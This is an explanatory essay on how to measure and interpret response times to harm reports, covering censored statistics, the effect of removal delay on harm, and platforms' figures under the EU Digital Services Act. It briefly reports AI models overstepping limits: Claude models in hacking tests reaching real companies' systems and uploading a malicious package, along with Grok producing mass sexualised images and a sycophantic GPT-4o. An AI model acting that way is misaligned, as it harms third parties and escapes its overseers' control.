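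Ranking by views makes sense if the aim is to reduce how often users see harmful posts. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) treats the harm of leaving a post in the queue as proportional to the views it collects there, and considers the problem of not knowing that number in advance. But ranking by views works poorly for many reports about AI. Dangerous medical advice in a private chat may have only one reader. Doe's picture had reached a little over a hundred people, which is very few by X's standards, but they may have included people she knew.

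### One thousand reports, several answers

Even a deployer that records every delay correctly has to choose which statistic to publish. Suppose it follows 1,000 reports for 30 days each. It closes 600 after one hour and 250 after three days, and 150 are still open on day 30.

| Statistic | Closed reports only | All 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22 hours | At least 5.3 days |
| Median | 1 hour | 1 hour |
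| 75th percentile | 3 days | 3 days |
| 90th percentile | 3 days | More than 30 days |
| Share closed within three days | 100% | 85% |

The median is the middle delay when the reports are ordered from fastest to slowest. It is one hour with or without the open reports, because more than half of all reports closed that quickly. The company could take a year to answer the other 150, or never answer them, and the median would stay the same.

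The 90th percentile is the delay that 90% of reports do not exceed. High percentiles, such as the 90th or 99th, are called tail percentiles, and they describe the longest waits. In this example the 90th percentile shows the problem only if the company counts reports that are still open. If it leaves them out, the figure falls from more than 30 days to three. Even a correct 90th percentile would miss the problem if the company ignored 5% of reports instead of 15%.

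A median that combines different kinds of report can hide long delays for severe ones. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 reports are severe and 120 of those are among the 150 still open. Only 30 of the 800 other reports are open. The median for severe reports is then more than 30 days, although the overall median is one hour. This could easily happen at an AI company if software closed simple complaints automatically while severe ones waited for someone to change the model. Splitting the figures by severity wouldn't help if the company still counted only closed reports. It might have closed 50 of the 80 closed severe reports within an hour, and it could truthfully publish a median of one hour for severe reports too.

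Statisticians call the 150 open reports censored because we know only that their final delays will be longer than 30 days. Leaving these reports out, or recording each delay as exactly 30 days, makes the company look faster than it is.

The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier curve, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The curve shows the share of reports still open at each age. Whenever reports close, its value is multiplied by the share of reports still under observation that remain open. In this example, 400 of 1,000 reports stay open after the first hour, and 150 of those 400 stay open after the third day. The curve falls to 0.4, then to 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.15, and stays there until day 30.

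Since the company has followed every report for 30 days, simple counting would give the same answer. The method becomes useful when some reports are newer. Suppose another 200 arrived yesterday, and staff closed 120 after an hour and left 80 open. Counting those 80 with the 150 older reports still open would suggest that the company leaves 19% of reports open, which is too high because it has had only a day to deal with the new ones. Dropping the 80 but keeping the 120 would give 13%, which is too low. The Kaplan–Meier calculation again gives 15%, because it includes all 200 for the first hour and removes the 80 only at the age of one day, after which their outcomes are unknown.

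This works only if newer reports close at about the same rate as older ones, which they may not do after a surge. The curve also can't extend beyond the age of the oldest report, so with 30 days of data it can't show when, or whether, the remaining 15% will close.

*Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019), which used Facebook's data, reports the 75th percentile of incident resolution times because occasional months-long cases would dominate a mean. These times include the time engineers spend developing and releasing fixes. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of the systems that run AI models for users, also stops at the 75th percentile, on the grounds that extreme cases are less useful for daily operations. In that study, the 75th percentile of the time taken to limit the damage from an incident rose from about 32 hours in April 2025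 to 49 in May. Stopping at the 75th percentile is reasonable for an engineer who wants to improve routine work, but the months-long cases may matter most for accountability.

Brooker (2026) uses service outages to show why the slowest cases matter. If the median outage lasts 30 minutes and the 99th percentile is ten hours, the mean is just over an hour. But the outages customers experience last about six hours on average, because a long outage affects many more customers than a short one. The same reasoning applies to people who come across a harmful picture after someone has reported it. Most of them see pictures that take a long time to remove, because those pictures are available for longer. The average delay per report can therefore be short even when a few very slow cases cause most of this exposure.

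The median and the tail can also change differently over time. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) compared failures of web and cloud services across two decades and found that the median recovery time had not improved, while the 95th percentile had improved a great deal. Someone who looked only at medians would have missed this improvement.

### When a better average is only luck

If a company's average response time falls by 10% from one quarter to the next, the company may have improved, or it may have had fewer difficult cases. Davidovič (2021), a Google engineer, argues in *Incident Metrics in SRE* that average repair times for software failures are too noisy to distinguish the two, which makes them poorly suited to making decisions or following trends.

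The argument rests on a simulation that uses companies' real incidents. The simulation draws two random groups from the same records, shortens every incident in one group by a fixed percentage, and compares the averages. A good measure should detect this improvement, but the average often doesn't, because one very long incident in either group outweighs a small improvement in all the rest. Even when no incidents are shortened, the average often appears to get much better or much worse.

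Davidovič used three datasets of 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents, of which 173, 103 and 609 came from 2019 (Nash, 2022, *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*). In a later talk, *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, Nash repeated the experiment with public incident reports, cutting every duration by 10%. For most companies, the results spread widely around 10%, and in many runs the improved group looked worse. Only the results for a company with thousands of incidents were close to the true change, and even those were sometimes wrong.

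The blog post *MTTR* (Surfing Complexity, 2024) shows how convincing a false trend in repair times can look. It uses artificial repair times with a true average of 15 minutes and averages them in batches of 25, each representing a month. In the first year, the monthly average started below five minutes, rose to about 12 in the third month, fell again, and jumped in the twelfth. A manager could have found an explanation for each change, but they were all due to chance.

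Critics of average repair time haven't persuaded everyone. In Google's *This is Fine! with Colette Alexander and Clint Byrum* (2026), recorded at a conference for reliability engineers, the two guests complain that a keynote speaker had brought the metric back. Alexander adds that a three-week incident may do a business little damage while a ten-minute one does a lot. This objection would hold even if the averages were perfectly precise.

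The objection about noise is much weaker for a large queue of reports. A company may have a hundred serious outages a year, but the deployer in the earlier examples receives 15,000 reports a month. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. If delays vary about as much as the outages in Brooker's example, the error in comparing two periods is roughly 29% with 100 cases in each, 12% with 609, and 2.4% with 15,000. A real improvement of 10% would not stand out from random error in the first two comparisons but would be fairly clear in the third. *DrP* (2025), a study of a tool that automates investigations at Meta, compares average resolution times with and without the tool over thousands of incidents and cites the sample size as a strength.

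An average can stay noisy even with a large number of reports. In the artificial data from Surfing Complexity, very long delays are common enough that the variance is infinite, so the square-root rule fails. The author believes real incidents behave this way but doesn't claim to have proved it. A deployer can avoid this problem by publishing the share of reports it closes within a fixed time, because a report that stays open for a year affects that share no more than one that just misses the limit. With 15,000 reports and a true share of 85%, the random error in the published share is about 0.3 percentage points.

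The reports also have to be reasonably independent. If 400 people report the same picture, one slow decision delays all 400 reports, so they give little more information than one. A surge affects thousands of reports at once. In the earlier example, it raised the monthly average from 29 minutes to 29 hours, far more than random error could explain, although the staff and their methods hadn't changed. The people who reported did wait longer, but that doesn't mean the team worked less well. Seeing the number of arrivals and the backlog alongside the delay would help a reader tell a surge from a decline in the team's work.

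Even a company with a huge queue may receive too few severe reports for their average delay to be reliable. *How long is a resilience event in a transmission system?* (2022), a study of how long power companies take to restore damaged lines, found that with fewer than 30 repairs the true mean could plausibly be less than half or more than double the estimate. Estimates of high percentiles were less certain than estimates of the median. A deployer that receives 20 reports of threats to life in a quarter would do better to list all 20 delays than to publish their average.

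## How much speed reduces harm

Deciding on a report two days sooner prevents only the harm that would have happened in those two days. The amount of harm depends on how many people have yet to see a picture on a social network, or how often a fault in an AI model recurs. Most of the evidence comes from social networks, where posts lose their audience quickly but illegal ones can stay up for weeks.

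### From posting to removal

Under the DSA, a platform that removes a post must send a statement of reasons for that decision to a public database. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Delayed takedown of illegal content on social media makes moderation ineffective*, collected the 2024 statements in which five large platforms cited illegality as the reason for removal. They measured delay from the date of posting to the date of removal, so it includes the time before anyone complained.

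They then fitted a curve to each platform's delays, assuming that an illegal post has the same chance of removal every day, however long it has been up. The share of posts still up after *t* days is then

*P*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*τ*),

where *τ* is the half-life, the time by which half the posts have gone. The mean delay is *τ*/ln 2, or about 1.44 half-lives.

| Platform | Statements | Half-life (days) | Mean delay (days) | Half-life when the fit favours slow removals (days) |
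|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 93,358 | 4 | 6 | 1,221 |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 21 | 30 | 390 |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 60 | 87 | 340 |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 94 | 136 | 360 |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 198 | 286 | 786 |

The last column comes from a second fit, which gives long delays more weight and produces very different results from the first. Many more TikTok posts are still up after two months than the roughly one in 33,000 that would remain if the four-day half-life held throughout. Truong and colleagues suggest that a post that survives its first days has fewer viewers and so becomes less likely to be reported.

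The platforms also remove different kinds of content. About 92% of YouTube's statements concern copyright, so its 286-day delay is weak evidence of how quickly it handles threats or abusive images. Truong and colleagues found that the mean delay for different types of illegal content ranged from 12 to 2,362 days on YouTube and from 1 to 54 days on TikTok.

These figures probably understate how long illegal posts stay up, because a post enters the data only when the platform removes it. They also cover a small and perhaps unusual part of moderation. Facebook cited illegality in about one statement in 57,000, since a platform can usually cite its own rules instead. The platforms supply the data, and Truong and colleagues left out X because its records looked suspicious. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), an audit of moderation around an election, found that X's recorded delays were exactly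 zero.

### What removal prevents

To estimate how much harm these delays cause, Truong and colleagues built an agent-based model, a simulation in which artificial users follow simple rules. Its 10,006 accounts are linked in the same way as real Twitter accounts were. At each step, an account may post a new message or repost one from its feed, favouring messages that are appealing, recent and already popular. About 1% of new messages are illegal, and a tenth of the accounts post most of them. Removing a message deletes it from every feed at once.

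The researchers ran the model 70 times without removal and 70 times at each removal speed. With a mean delay below about nine hours, removal cut the number of illegal posts in feeds, views of those posts (impressions) and users who saw any (reach) by 95–100% each. With a mean delay of one day, impressions and reach fell by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal had a negligible effect on the amount of illegal content in feeds. By the first set of half-lives, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube are all past that point.

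Changing the number of high-risk accounts, the volume of illegal content or the shape of the network made no significant difference. Other assumptions matter more. The model assumes people share illegal posts as readily as legal ones. If people share scams more readily than ordinary posts, delay does more harm than the model suggests. The model also removes posts regardless of how many people are seeing them, whereas real users are more likely to report a post that many of them see, which would make moderation more useful than its average delay implies. The network comes from Twitter, where posts travel between followers, while TikTok and YouTube rely heavily on recommendations.

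The simulation may also be too coarse to show what difference a few hours make. Each step appears to represent one day, since accounts act according to how often real users post in a day, and a half-life in days sets the chance that a post survives each step. Real posts do much of their spreading within the first day. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, estimated that a typical tweet gets half its views in about 80 minutes. After 24 hours, about 95% of tweets were getting almost no new views.

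Measurements on Facebook also suggest that 60% is too optimistic. In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023), Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues tracked posts by 2,551 American news publishers around the Capitol riot of January 2021. Posts got 90% of their likes, comments and shares within 30 hours. The removed posts had been up for a median of 21 hours, and removal prevented only 21% of their predicted engagement. Six days after the riot, Facebook began removing older posts, and those 1,416 removals prevented less than 1% of predicted engagement.

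Goldstein and colleagues checked posts once a day, so they could have missed some that Facebook deleted within hours, and those early removals prevent the most engagement. They also couldn't tell whether Facebook or the publisher had deleted a post. But a later study with more frequent checks got a similar result. *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) estimated that removals prevented 24–30% of predicted engagement on Facebook news pages in three languages. Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025) reports that posts in that study took a median of three hours to get half their engagement, and that most of the removed posts were spam.

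### Why the first hour counts most

Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, approached the problem through the replies and reposts that a harmful post prompts. Suppose each harmful post directly prompts *n* others on average, and each of those prompts *n* more. When *n* is below 1 the chain dies out, and the total, including the original, is

1 + *n* + *n*² + … = 1/(1 − *n*).

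If moderators remove every harmful post at a time Δ after it appears, each prompts a smaller number, *n*_Δ, and the total falls to 1/(1 − *n*_Δ). The share of harmful posts avoided is therefore

1 − (1 − *n*)/(1 − *n*_Δ).

Schneider and Rizoiu estimated the numbers from two Twitter hashtags, #climatescam, used to dispute climate change, and #americafirst, used for nationalist politics. For the first, *n* was 0.75, so one post led to four in total. After 24 hours a post had already prompted about 0.65 others, and removing it then brought the total down to about 2.8, a cut of 29%. For the second, *n* was 0.44 and the cut was 13%. The other rows here follow from the same equations:

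| Time until removal | #climatescam | #americafirst |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 75% | 44% |
| 10 minutes | 58% | 30% |
| 1 hour | 47% | 23% |
| 24 hours | 29% | 13% |
| 48 hours | 26% | 12% |
| 7 days | 20% | 9% |

Immediate removal doesn't prevent 100% of the harm because the original post still counts. Cutting removal time from a day to an hour avoids much more harm than cutting it from a week to two days. Late removal also does more good for the more viral topic, because each post that moderators prevent would have had more descendants. This generously assumes that moderators find and remove every descendant as promptly as the original.

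Schneider and Rizoiu agree with Truong and colleagues that the benefit of removing content falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows, and that removal after a day leaves much of the harm in place. Schneider and Rizoiu estimate that removal after a day reduces harm by 13–29%, while Truong and colleagues estimate 60%. The two models measure different quantities, but the Facebook measurements are closer to the lower range, which is probably the better guide for public posts that spread quickly.

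A sensible deadline also depends on the platform. Schneider and Rizoiu quote the half-life of a post's attention as 24 minutes on Twitter, 105 minutes on Facebook, 20 hours on Instagram and 8.8 days on YouTube. A platform that took the full 48 hours allowed by the Take It Down Act would act after a typical tweet had received most of its attention, but early in the life of a typical YouTube video.

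Both models measure response time from when the post appears, but a post may be flagged long after that. The DSA contains no 24-hour limit for acting on flagged content, although Schneider and Rizoiu describe this as the EU's limit.

### The time before anyone reports

Most platforms reported a median of less than 24 hours from notice to action in 2024, according to Truong and colleagues. In their own data for the same year, the median time from posting to removal ranged from 4 days on TikTok to 198 days on YouTube. If the two sets of figures describe similar posts, most of the delay comes before anyone notifies the platform.

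The two sets of figures may not describe similar posts. The first covers notices the platform refused as well as those it granted, and the second includes posts the platform found for itself. Also, with a median under a day, nearly half the notices could still have taken much longer. But in older reports under German and Austrian law, 80% of removals of illegal content happened within 24 hours. If that held for Facebook's removals in 2024, at most 20% would have waited more than a day after a notice. Half had been up for more than 21 days, so at least 30% would have been up for 20 days or more before the notice arrived.

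Faster review can do little for posts like these. If a post has been up for 29 days when someone reports it, and the platform takes one more day to act, an instant decision would shorten its time online by about 3%. The platform would help more people by finding such posts sooner or making them easier to report. Those changes wouldn't improve its published time-to-action, and could make it worse by sending reviewers more cases.

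The time a report waits in the queue matters far more when someone reports the post early. If the rate of new views on a tweet halves every 80 minutes and someone reports it after half an hour, about 77% of its views are still to come. Removing the tweet an hour after the report prevents 46% of all the views it would have had, while removing it the next day prevents almost none.

In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence on timing in real reposts. They studied the corrections that volunteers write and X displays under misleading posts. A correction cut later reposts by 61% on average, but the median one appeared 18 hours after the post, so total reposts fell by only 15%. They estimate that total reposts would have fallen by 52% if every correction had appeared after two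 hours. After 24 hours the effect was no longer statistically significant. Removing a post at the same moment should prevent more reposts, because a correction leaves the post up.

### Faults that keep producing harm

Most of a picture's limited audience sees it early, but a fault in an AI model can keep causing new harm for as long as people use the product. Each day of delay in fixing the fault may therefore do as much harm as the one before.

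As an invented example, suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice 40 times a day. The first report arrives after 5 days, and the deployer takes another 10 to fix the fault. That makes 600 harmful answers, 200 before the report and 400 while it was in the deployer's queue. Some changes would help more than others:

| What changes | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 |
| The first report arrives after 1 day | 440 |
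| The fix takes 5 days | 400 |
| A day after the report, a temporary filter stops 80% of the answers; the fix still takes 10 days | 312 |

Here the deployer's own delay accounts for most of the harm, whereas Truong and colleagues' figures suggest the reverse for illegal posts. The temporary filter reduces harm more than halving the repair time does.

Grok's image editing shows how quickly an AI system can produce harmful images. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted on X in nine days. They estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women, which is about 200,000 a day or more than 8,000 an hour. The number of images dropped significantly after X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January. At the average rate, imposing that limit a day earlier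 would have prevented about 200,000 sexualised images, while deleting Jane Doe's picture a day earlier would have dealt with only that picture.

The rate was far from steady. Grok had posted only about 312,000 images in the previous nine days, and interest rose sharply after Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini. When misuse is spreading like this, each day of delay allows more harm than the day before, so the calculation with 40 answers a day understates the harm from delay. Other faults may do less harm over time as people stop using the feature or learn to avoid the problem.

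A fault can also run for months without a report. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs of its Claude models and found three incidents in which the models had reached real companies' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April. Staff began the review on 23 July, after a similar disclosure by OpenAI, and stopped all such tests that day. They had identified all three by the 24th and contacted the companies on the 27th. The two companies Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the incidents. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the first review missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September.

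These were tests of hacking ability rather than a product in public use. Nobody knew about the incidents for about three months, but staff acted within days once they knew where to look. In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The registry's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour, without anyone reporting it, but 15 real systems had already run it.

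### Which reports can wait

A longer review is justified when the mistakes it prevents would do more harm than the delay allows. If *p* is the chance that a report is justified and *v* is the daily harm when it is, then *d* extra days of review allow an expected harm of about *p* × *v* × *d*. When someone's life is threatened, even a few minutes can be too long.

Intimate images posted without consent also need a decision within hours, because most viewers may not have seen them yet and wrongly removing one usually does little damage. Removal is still worthwhile weeks later, even though the models would show almost no benefit. The models measure harm by the number of viewers, but the harm to the person shown can depend on who those viewers are. Anyone who finds an old image can copy it, and the person shown has to live with knowing it is still online.

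Allegations of defamation and complaints about satire are better suited to slow review. Establishing the facts may take days, wrongful removal silences someone, and a typical post gets few new viewers after the first day or two. Truong and colleagues recommend immediate removal only for obviously illegal content, partly because tight deadlines can make decisions worse. For other content, they suggest that platforms limit a post's circulation during review.

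That compromise could preserve much of the benefit of speed. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, fitted a model to 10.5 million tweets about false claims in the 2020 American election. In the model, deleting everything on a topic after 30 minutes cut posts by 94%, and doing so after four hours cut them by 56%. Making the topic just 10% less viral after four hours still cut posts by 45%. These results assume that the platform acts on every false claim, and the benefit is much smaller if it catches only one in five.

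Holding a post back entirely is less selective. In *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026), where language models play the users, a six-hour hold prevented 42% of hateful spread but also 13% of harmless activity. Holds of 5 to 30 minutes prevented less than 1.5%.

With a model fault, delay doesn't become less harmful as the report ages, because *v* stays roughly constant. A deployer can still take time over a careful repair if it first limits the damage, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. If it can't do that quickly, whether to keep the feature running until the fix is ready depends on how serious the fault is. The deployer can wait a week for a well-tested fix if its chatbot sometimes gives a wrong opening time, but may have to turn the feature off if the chatbot recommends lethal doses.

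## What platforms' own figures under the Digital Services Act show

The DSA has produced two public records of how platforms handle reports. In transparency reports, companies publish median response times without the underlying data. The DSA Transparency Database holds hundreds of millions of statements of reasons, one for each decision to remove or restrict content, but outsiders can't calculate response times from them because they don't include the date the platform received the report.

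### Two records of the same decisions

Companies used to write transparency reports in whatever format they liked, which made them hard to compare. Since July 2025 they have had to collect their figures to fit the European Commission's template. Very large platforms and search engines publish their reports within two months of the end of each half-year. The Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists a first round of these reports from February 2026, covering July to December 2025, and a second from August 2026.

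The database opened in September 2023, and anyone can search or download it. A statement gives the kind of content, the grounds for the decision, whether software was used, and several dates, but it doesn't identify the post or its author. The database now uses the same categories as the template. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), this allows people to check one against the other on a large scale.

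*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares eight platforms' reports for the first harmonised half-year with all 630 million statements they submitted in those six months. The platforms are Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube.

### What the medians leave out

The instructions that the European Commission attached to the template define several medians, all in hours:

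| What the company times | Start | End | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming an authority's order | Order arrives | Company confirms receipt | Nothing, but an automatic reply within an hour may count as zero |
| Carrying out an authority's order | Order arrives | Order takes effect | Nothing stated |
| Acting on a notice | Notice arrives | Action takes effect | Refused notices |
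| Deciding an internal complaint | User sends the complaint | Company tells the user its decision | Complaints that end without a decision |
| Settling a dispute out of court | Dispute reaches the independent body | Body tells the company its decision | Disputes that end without a decision |

Choosing to leave out refused notices can greatly change the result, because a platform may refuse most of them. According to The Star's *TikTok reaches 159 million monthly active users in Europe* (2025), TikTok received 231,711 reports in the second half of 2024 about 122,913 items that users thought illegal, and acted against 34,632 (28%) of those items.

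Suppose a platform with a similar pattern receives 1,000 notices. It refuses 720 of them after an hour each and acts on the other 280 after 30 hours each. Its median time is one hour if it counts the refusals and 30 hours if it doesn't, and the instructions allow either. At a platform where difficult refusals take longer than the notices it acts on, leaving out refusals would lower the median instead.

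The instructions for this median don't cover notices that are still open, which can't count toward it because there is no action to time. They also don't specify whether a notice belongs to the half-year in which it arrived or the one in which the company acted. Suppose a platform acts on 1,000 notices in two hours each and leaves another 1,200 open for more than three months, into the next half-year. In that half-year, it acts on all 1,200 and on 1,000 new notices, which again take two hours each. If the platform sorts notices by date of action, its median rises from two hours to more than three months in the second half-year. If it sorts them by date of arrival, the 1,200 may not appear in either report.

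The time for a notice ends when the action takes effect, even if nobody has told the person who sent it. KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* found that 43% of the 2024/2025 audit reports gave a negative opinion on the DSA's rule about timely notification, more than on any other rule. The time for a complaint, by contrast, runs until the user hears the decision.

The template divides the median time for handling notices into narrow categories. It has separate rows for deepfakes that use another person's features without consent, with versions for women and for minors, so a European in Jane Doe's position could see how long a platform typically takes to handle notices like hers. Companies must sort notices by what the sender alleges, so the median for hate speech may include posts that the platform removed for another reason.

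A platform doesn't have to publish a response time for content it finds itself. It does have to describe how much illegal or forbidden content users see, for example as a share of all views, and where applicable estimate how many views such content gets before the platform acts. Those estimates reflect the harm done more closely than any response time. But companies give them as free text, in whatever form they choose, so they are much harder to compare than median response times.

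### Response times outside the template

Companies also quote response times in press statements and other reports, often for a different set of cases. TikTok said that in the second half of 2024 it took "under seven hours" to react to reports of illegal content. A year later, according to Social Media Today, it received 56,549 reports of illegal hate speech about 30,128 pieces of content, and its median response time for those reports was 3.05 hours. Because the later figure covers only hate speech, the two figures don't show that TikTok became twice as fast.

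TikTok also said it reviewed 88.7% of user-flagged content within 24 hours. If that share holds for the hate speech reports, about 3,400 of the 30,128 pieces of content took more than a day to review, even though the median was about three hours.

LinkedIn reviewed each of its 25 hate speech notices within 24 hours in the second half of 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published LinkedIn's hate speech moderation report* (2026). That is a better rate than TikTok's 88.7%, but it is based on few notices. If LinkedIn normally met the limit as often as TikTok did, it would still have had about a one in 20 chance of meeting it for all 25.

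Snapchat aims to answer trusted flaggers within 48 hours. Its parent company, Snap, described this as a limit for complex cases in which it asks for more information, and said the median response time was much shorter, according to notes published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU child-safety programme.

Snap's worldwide transparency report gives a median "turnaround time" that starts when Snap detects a violation, whether through a report or its own software. Its safety teams took about 10.5 million enforcement actions in the second half of 2025. A message that software flags and deletes seconds later can lower the median even though nobody reported it. The median could therefore be very short while people who send reports wait for days.

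In the second half of 2025, Automattic's median handling time for Tumblr notices still didn't distinguish replies from removals. Tumblr received 120 notices, and Automattic used no automated tools to handle them. With so few cases, it could have published the handling time for each one.

### Most user reports are not notices

Someone who uses the ordinary "report" button to say that a post breaks the platform's rules, rather than the law, may not have sent a notice. In the second half of 2025, LinkedIn removed 11,945 pieces of content for hate speech and had found 136 of them without a user report. The other 11,800 or so removals presumably followed user reports of some kind, but LinkedIn counted only 25 legal notices about hate speech.

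The template does not include a median response time for the ordinary reports. If AI deployers published a figure calculated the same way, it would omit most complaints about dangerous advice or a chatbot's behaviour, since few of those allege a crime or cite a law.

The distinction may also explain some of the discrepancies that Trujillo and colleagues found. They counted the actions that each platform attributed to notices, first in the database and then in its report:

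| Platform | Ordinary notices, database | Ordinary notices, report | Trusted flaggers, database | Trusted flaggers, report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 186,213 | 155,213 | 809 | 1,116 |
| Instagram | 81,599 | 89,275 | 208 | 476 |
| LinkedIn | 24,570 | 484 | None | None |
| Pinterest | 335 | 1,362 | None | 362 |
| Snapchat | 1,755,538 | 2,961 | 390 | 407 |
| TikTok | 59,412 | 95,993 | 163 | 120 |
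| X | None | 388,095 | None | 922 |
| YouTube | 210,933 | 418,761 | 1 | 84 |

For Facebook and Instagram, the counts of ordinary notices in the database and in the platforms' own reports roughly match. Snapchat's database count is nearly 600 times the count in its report, and LinkedIn's is about 50 times. This may be because both companies label ordinary user reports as legal notices in the database but not in their own reports, though nothing in the public data confirms it.

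X has the opposite problem. It reported 388,095 actions after ordinary notices, but none of its statements in the database has that label. X submitted only about 220,000 statements of any kind, so even if all of them followed a notice, they would cover 57% of those actions.

The gaps are even larger for content that platforms say they found on their own and removed under their own rules. YouTube reported 29.95 million such actions on users' content but submitted only about 170,000 statements for them to the database. X reported 20.87 million and submitted no statements. TikTok reported about 50% more actions than the database shows.

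Trujillo and colleagues caution that a mismatch proves the two records are inconsistent but doesn't show which is right. The cause could be a mistake, a different reading of the law, or a different way of counting actions or assigning them to periods. The comparison also wouldn't reveal any actions that a platform left out of both records.

Mismatched counts also make the medians less reliable. Snapchat's notice median could describe about 3,000 actions or 1.8 million, depending on which count is correct, and there is little reason to expect the same median for both. Figures reported under the same template may also measure different things. YouTube reported that its software's recall, the share of violations it catches, was 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements, and these two numbers seem unlikely to measure the same thing.

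### Late paperwork is not late action

The DSA requires platforms to send statements to the database "without undue delay". Trujillo and colleagues calculated the average time between decision and submission for each day. The median of these daily averages was 30.9 days for X and 17.6 days for TikTok, compared with one day for YouTube and less than a day for the other five platforms. X submitted nothing on 52 of the 184 days, and TikTok submitted nothing on 36. Pinterest stopped submitting for 16 days in October and then caught up within about nine days.

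These delays don't measure how fast a platform acts on a report. X could delete a picture ten minutes after a report and send the statement a month later, while another platform could leave a picture up for a year and send the statement within seconds of removing it.

Late statements matter to anyone following events as they happen. In the Grok scandal of January 2026, about two weeks passed between the surge of images and X's announcement of restrictions. If X's statements had arrived a month late, the database would have shown its decisions from those weeks only after people had moved on from arguing about its response.

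### The missing date

The database has the dates of posting (*h*) and decision (*a*), but not the date the platform received a notice (*r*). An outsider can therefore calculate only *a* − *h*, not time-to-action, *a* − *r*.

That does set an upper limit. Nobody can report a post before it exists, so

*a* − *r* ≤ *a* − *h*.

If a post went up on 1 March and the platform removed it on 30 March, time-to-action was between zero and 29 days. This upper limit is informative when posts come down quickly, but almost useless for Pinterest, where the median gap between posting and decision was 372 days.

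The same inequality can show that a platform's published median is too high, but not that it is too low, which matters more because it makes the platform look faster than it was. Suppose the database shows that a platform decided half of its notice-based cases within five days of posting. If the two records cover the same cases, the median time from notice to action can't be more than five days, so a report giving eight days must be wrong. But if the report gives two hours, an outsider can't use the database to disprove it.

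Adding the date of the notice would fix that problem but leave others. Platforms submit statements only when they restrict something, so notices that were refused or are still open never appear. And because a statement doesn't identify the post, someone who reported a picture can't look up her own case to check the dates.

### X's same-day decisions

Nearly all of X's statements give the day the content was posted as the decision date, and X says it used no automation. If both are accurate, then for more than 200,000 items, someone noticed the post, reported it, and got a decision from a human reviewer on the day it went up. Trujillo and colleagues call this implausible and note that X's data has had serious inconsistencies since the database began. X's software might be copying the decision date into the posting date field, which would be a clerical error rather than a false claim of speed,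 but the public data isn't enough to tell.

X also labelled about 218,000 of its statements as concerning synthetic media (artificially generated or altered material) and only a few dozen as text, which would be strange for a service built around short written posts. TikTok never used the synthetic media label. A search of the database for how quickly platforms remove AI-generated pictures would therefore return nearly all of X's removals and none of TikTok's.

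X's transparency report is much more detailed and consistent than its database entries, which Trujillo and colleagues take as a sign that separate teams prepare them. The faulty dates in the database are therefore a poor reason to dismiss the report's medians, though they do make the database unusable for checking those medians.

The European Parliament elections of June 2024 were a chance to test whether the database could reveal changes in platforms' behaviour. *When Transparency Falls Short* examined 1.58 billion statements from the same eight platforms between March and October, and compared the months before the vote, the weeks until Parliament elected the Commission's president in July, and the months afterwards. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube had described the most extensive preparations in their own risk reports, but the study found no meaningful change in any platform's moderation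 around the elections.

Perhaps the platforms changed little, or made their changes before March. The database might also be too crude to show what they did, a limitation noted in the study. If the database can't distinguish between these explanations for an event planned years in advance, it is unlikely to show whether a platform sped up its handling of one kind of report.

The eight platforms submitted nearly 200 million statements a month during the election study, but about 105 million a month in the second half of 2025. They may have removed less, or they may have reported less of what they removed.

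### Reading one platform over time

The medians are most useful for following a single service from one half-year to the next, because most of the quirks in a company's figures stay the same if its method does. If a platform's median for notices about deepfakes doubled between the February and August reports, the cause might be slower staff, harder cases, or old notices that the platform had finally dealt with. The template also includes the number of notices received and actions taken, which helps somewhat in telling these causes apart, but it doesn't include the backlog.

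A reader has to check that the method stayed the same. Companies may correct old reports if they explain the changes and keep every version public for at least five years. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report* (2026) came out on 27 February, and version 2.0 followed on 1 April. Someone who compared Snapchat's August report with the wrong version could mistake a correction for a change in performance.

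Another sensible use of the figures is to compare trusted flaggers with everyone else. If trusted flaggers' notices took longer, the platform might be failing to give them priority, or the flaggers might be sending harder cases. But the numbers are often too small for a reliable comparison. TikTok reported 120 actions after trusted flaggers' notices in the half-year, and YouTube reported 84. Across fourteen main categories of illegal content, each platform averaged fewer than nine actions per category, so one or two difficult cases could move a category's median a long way.

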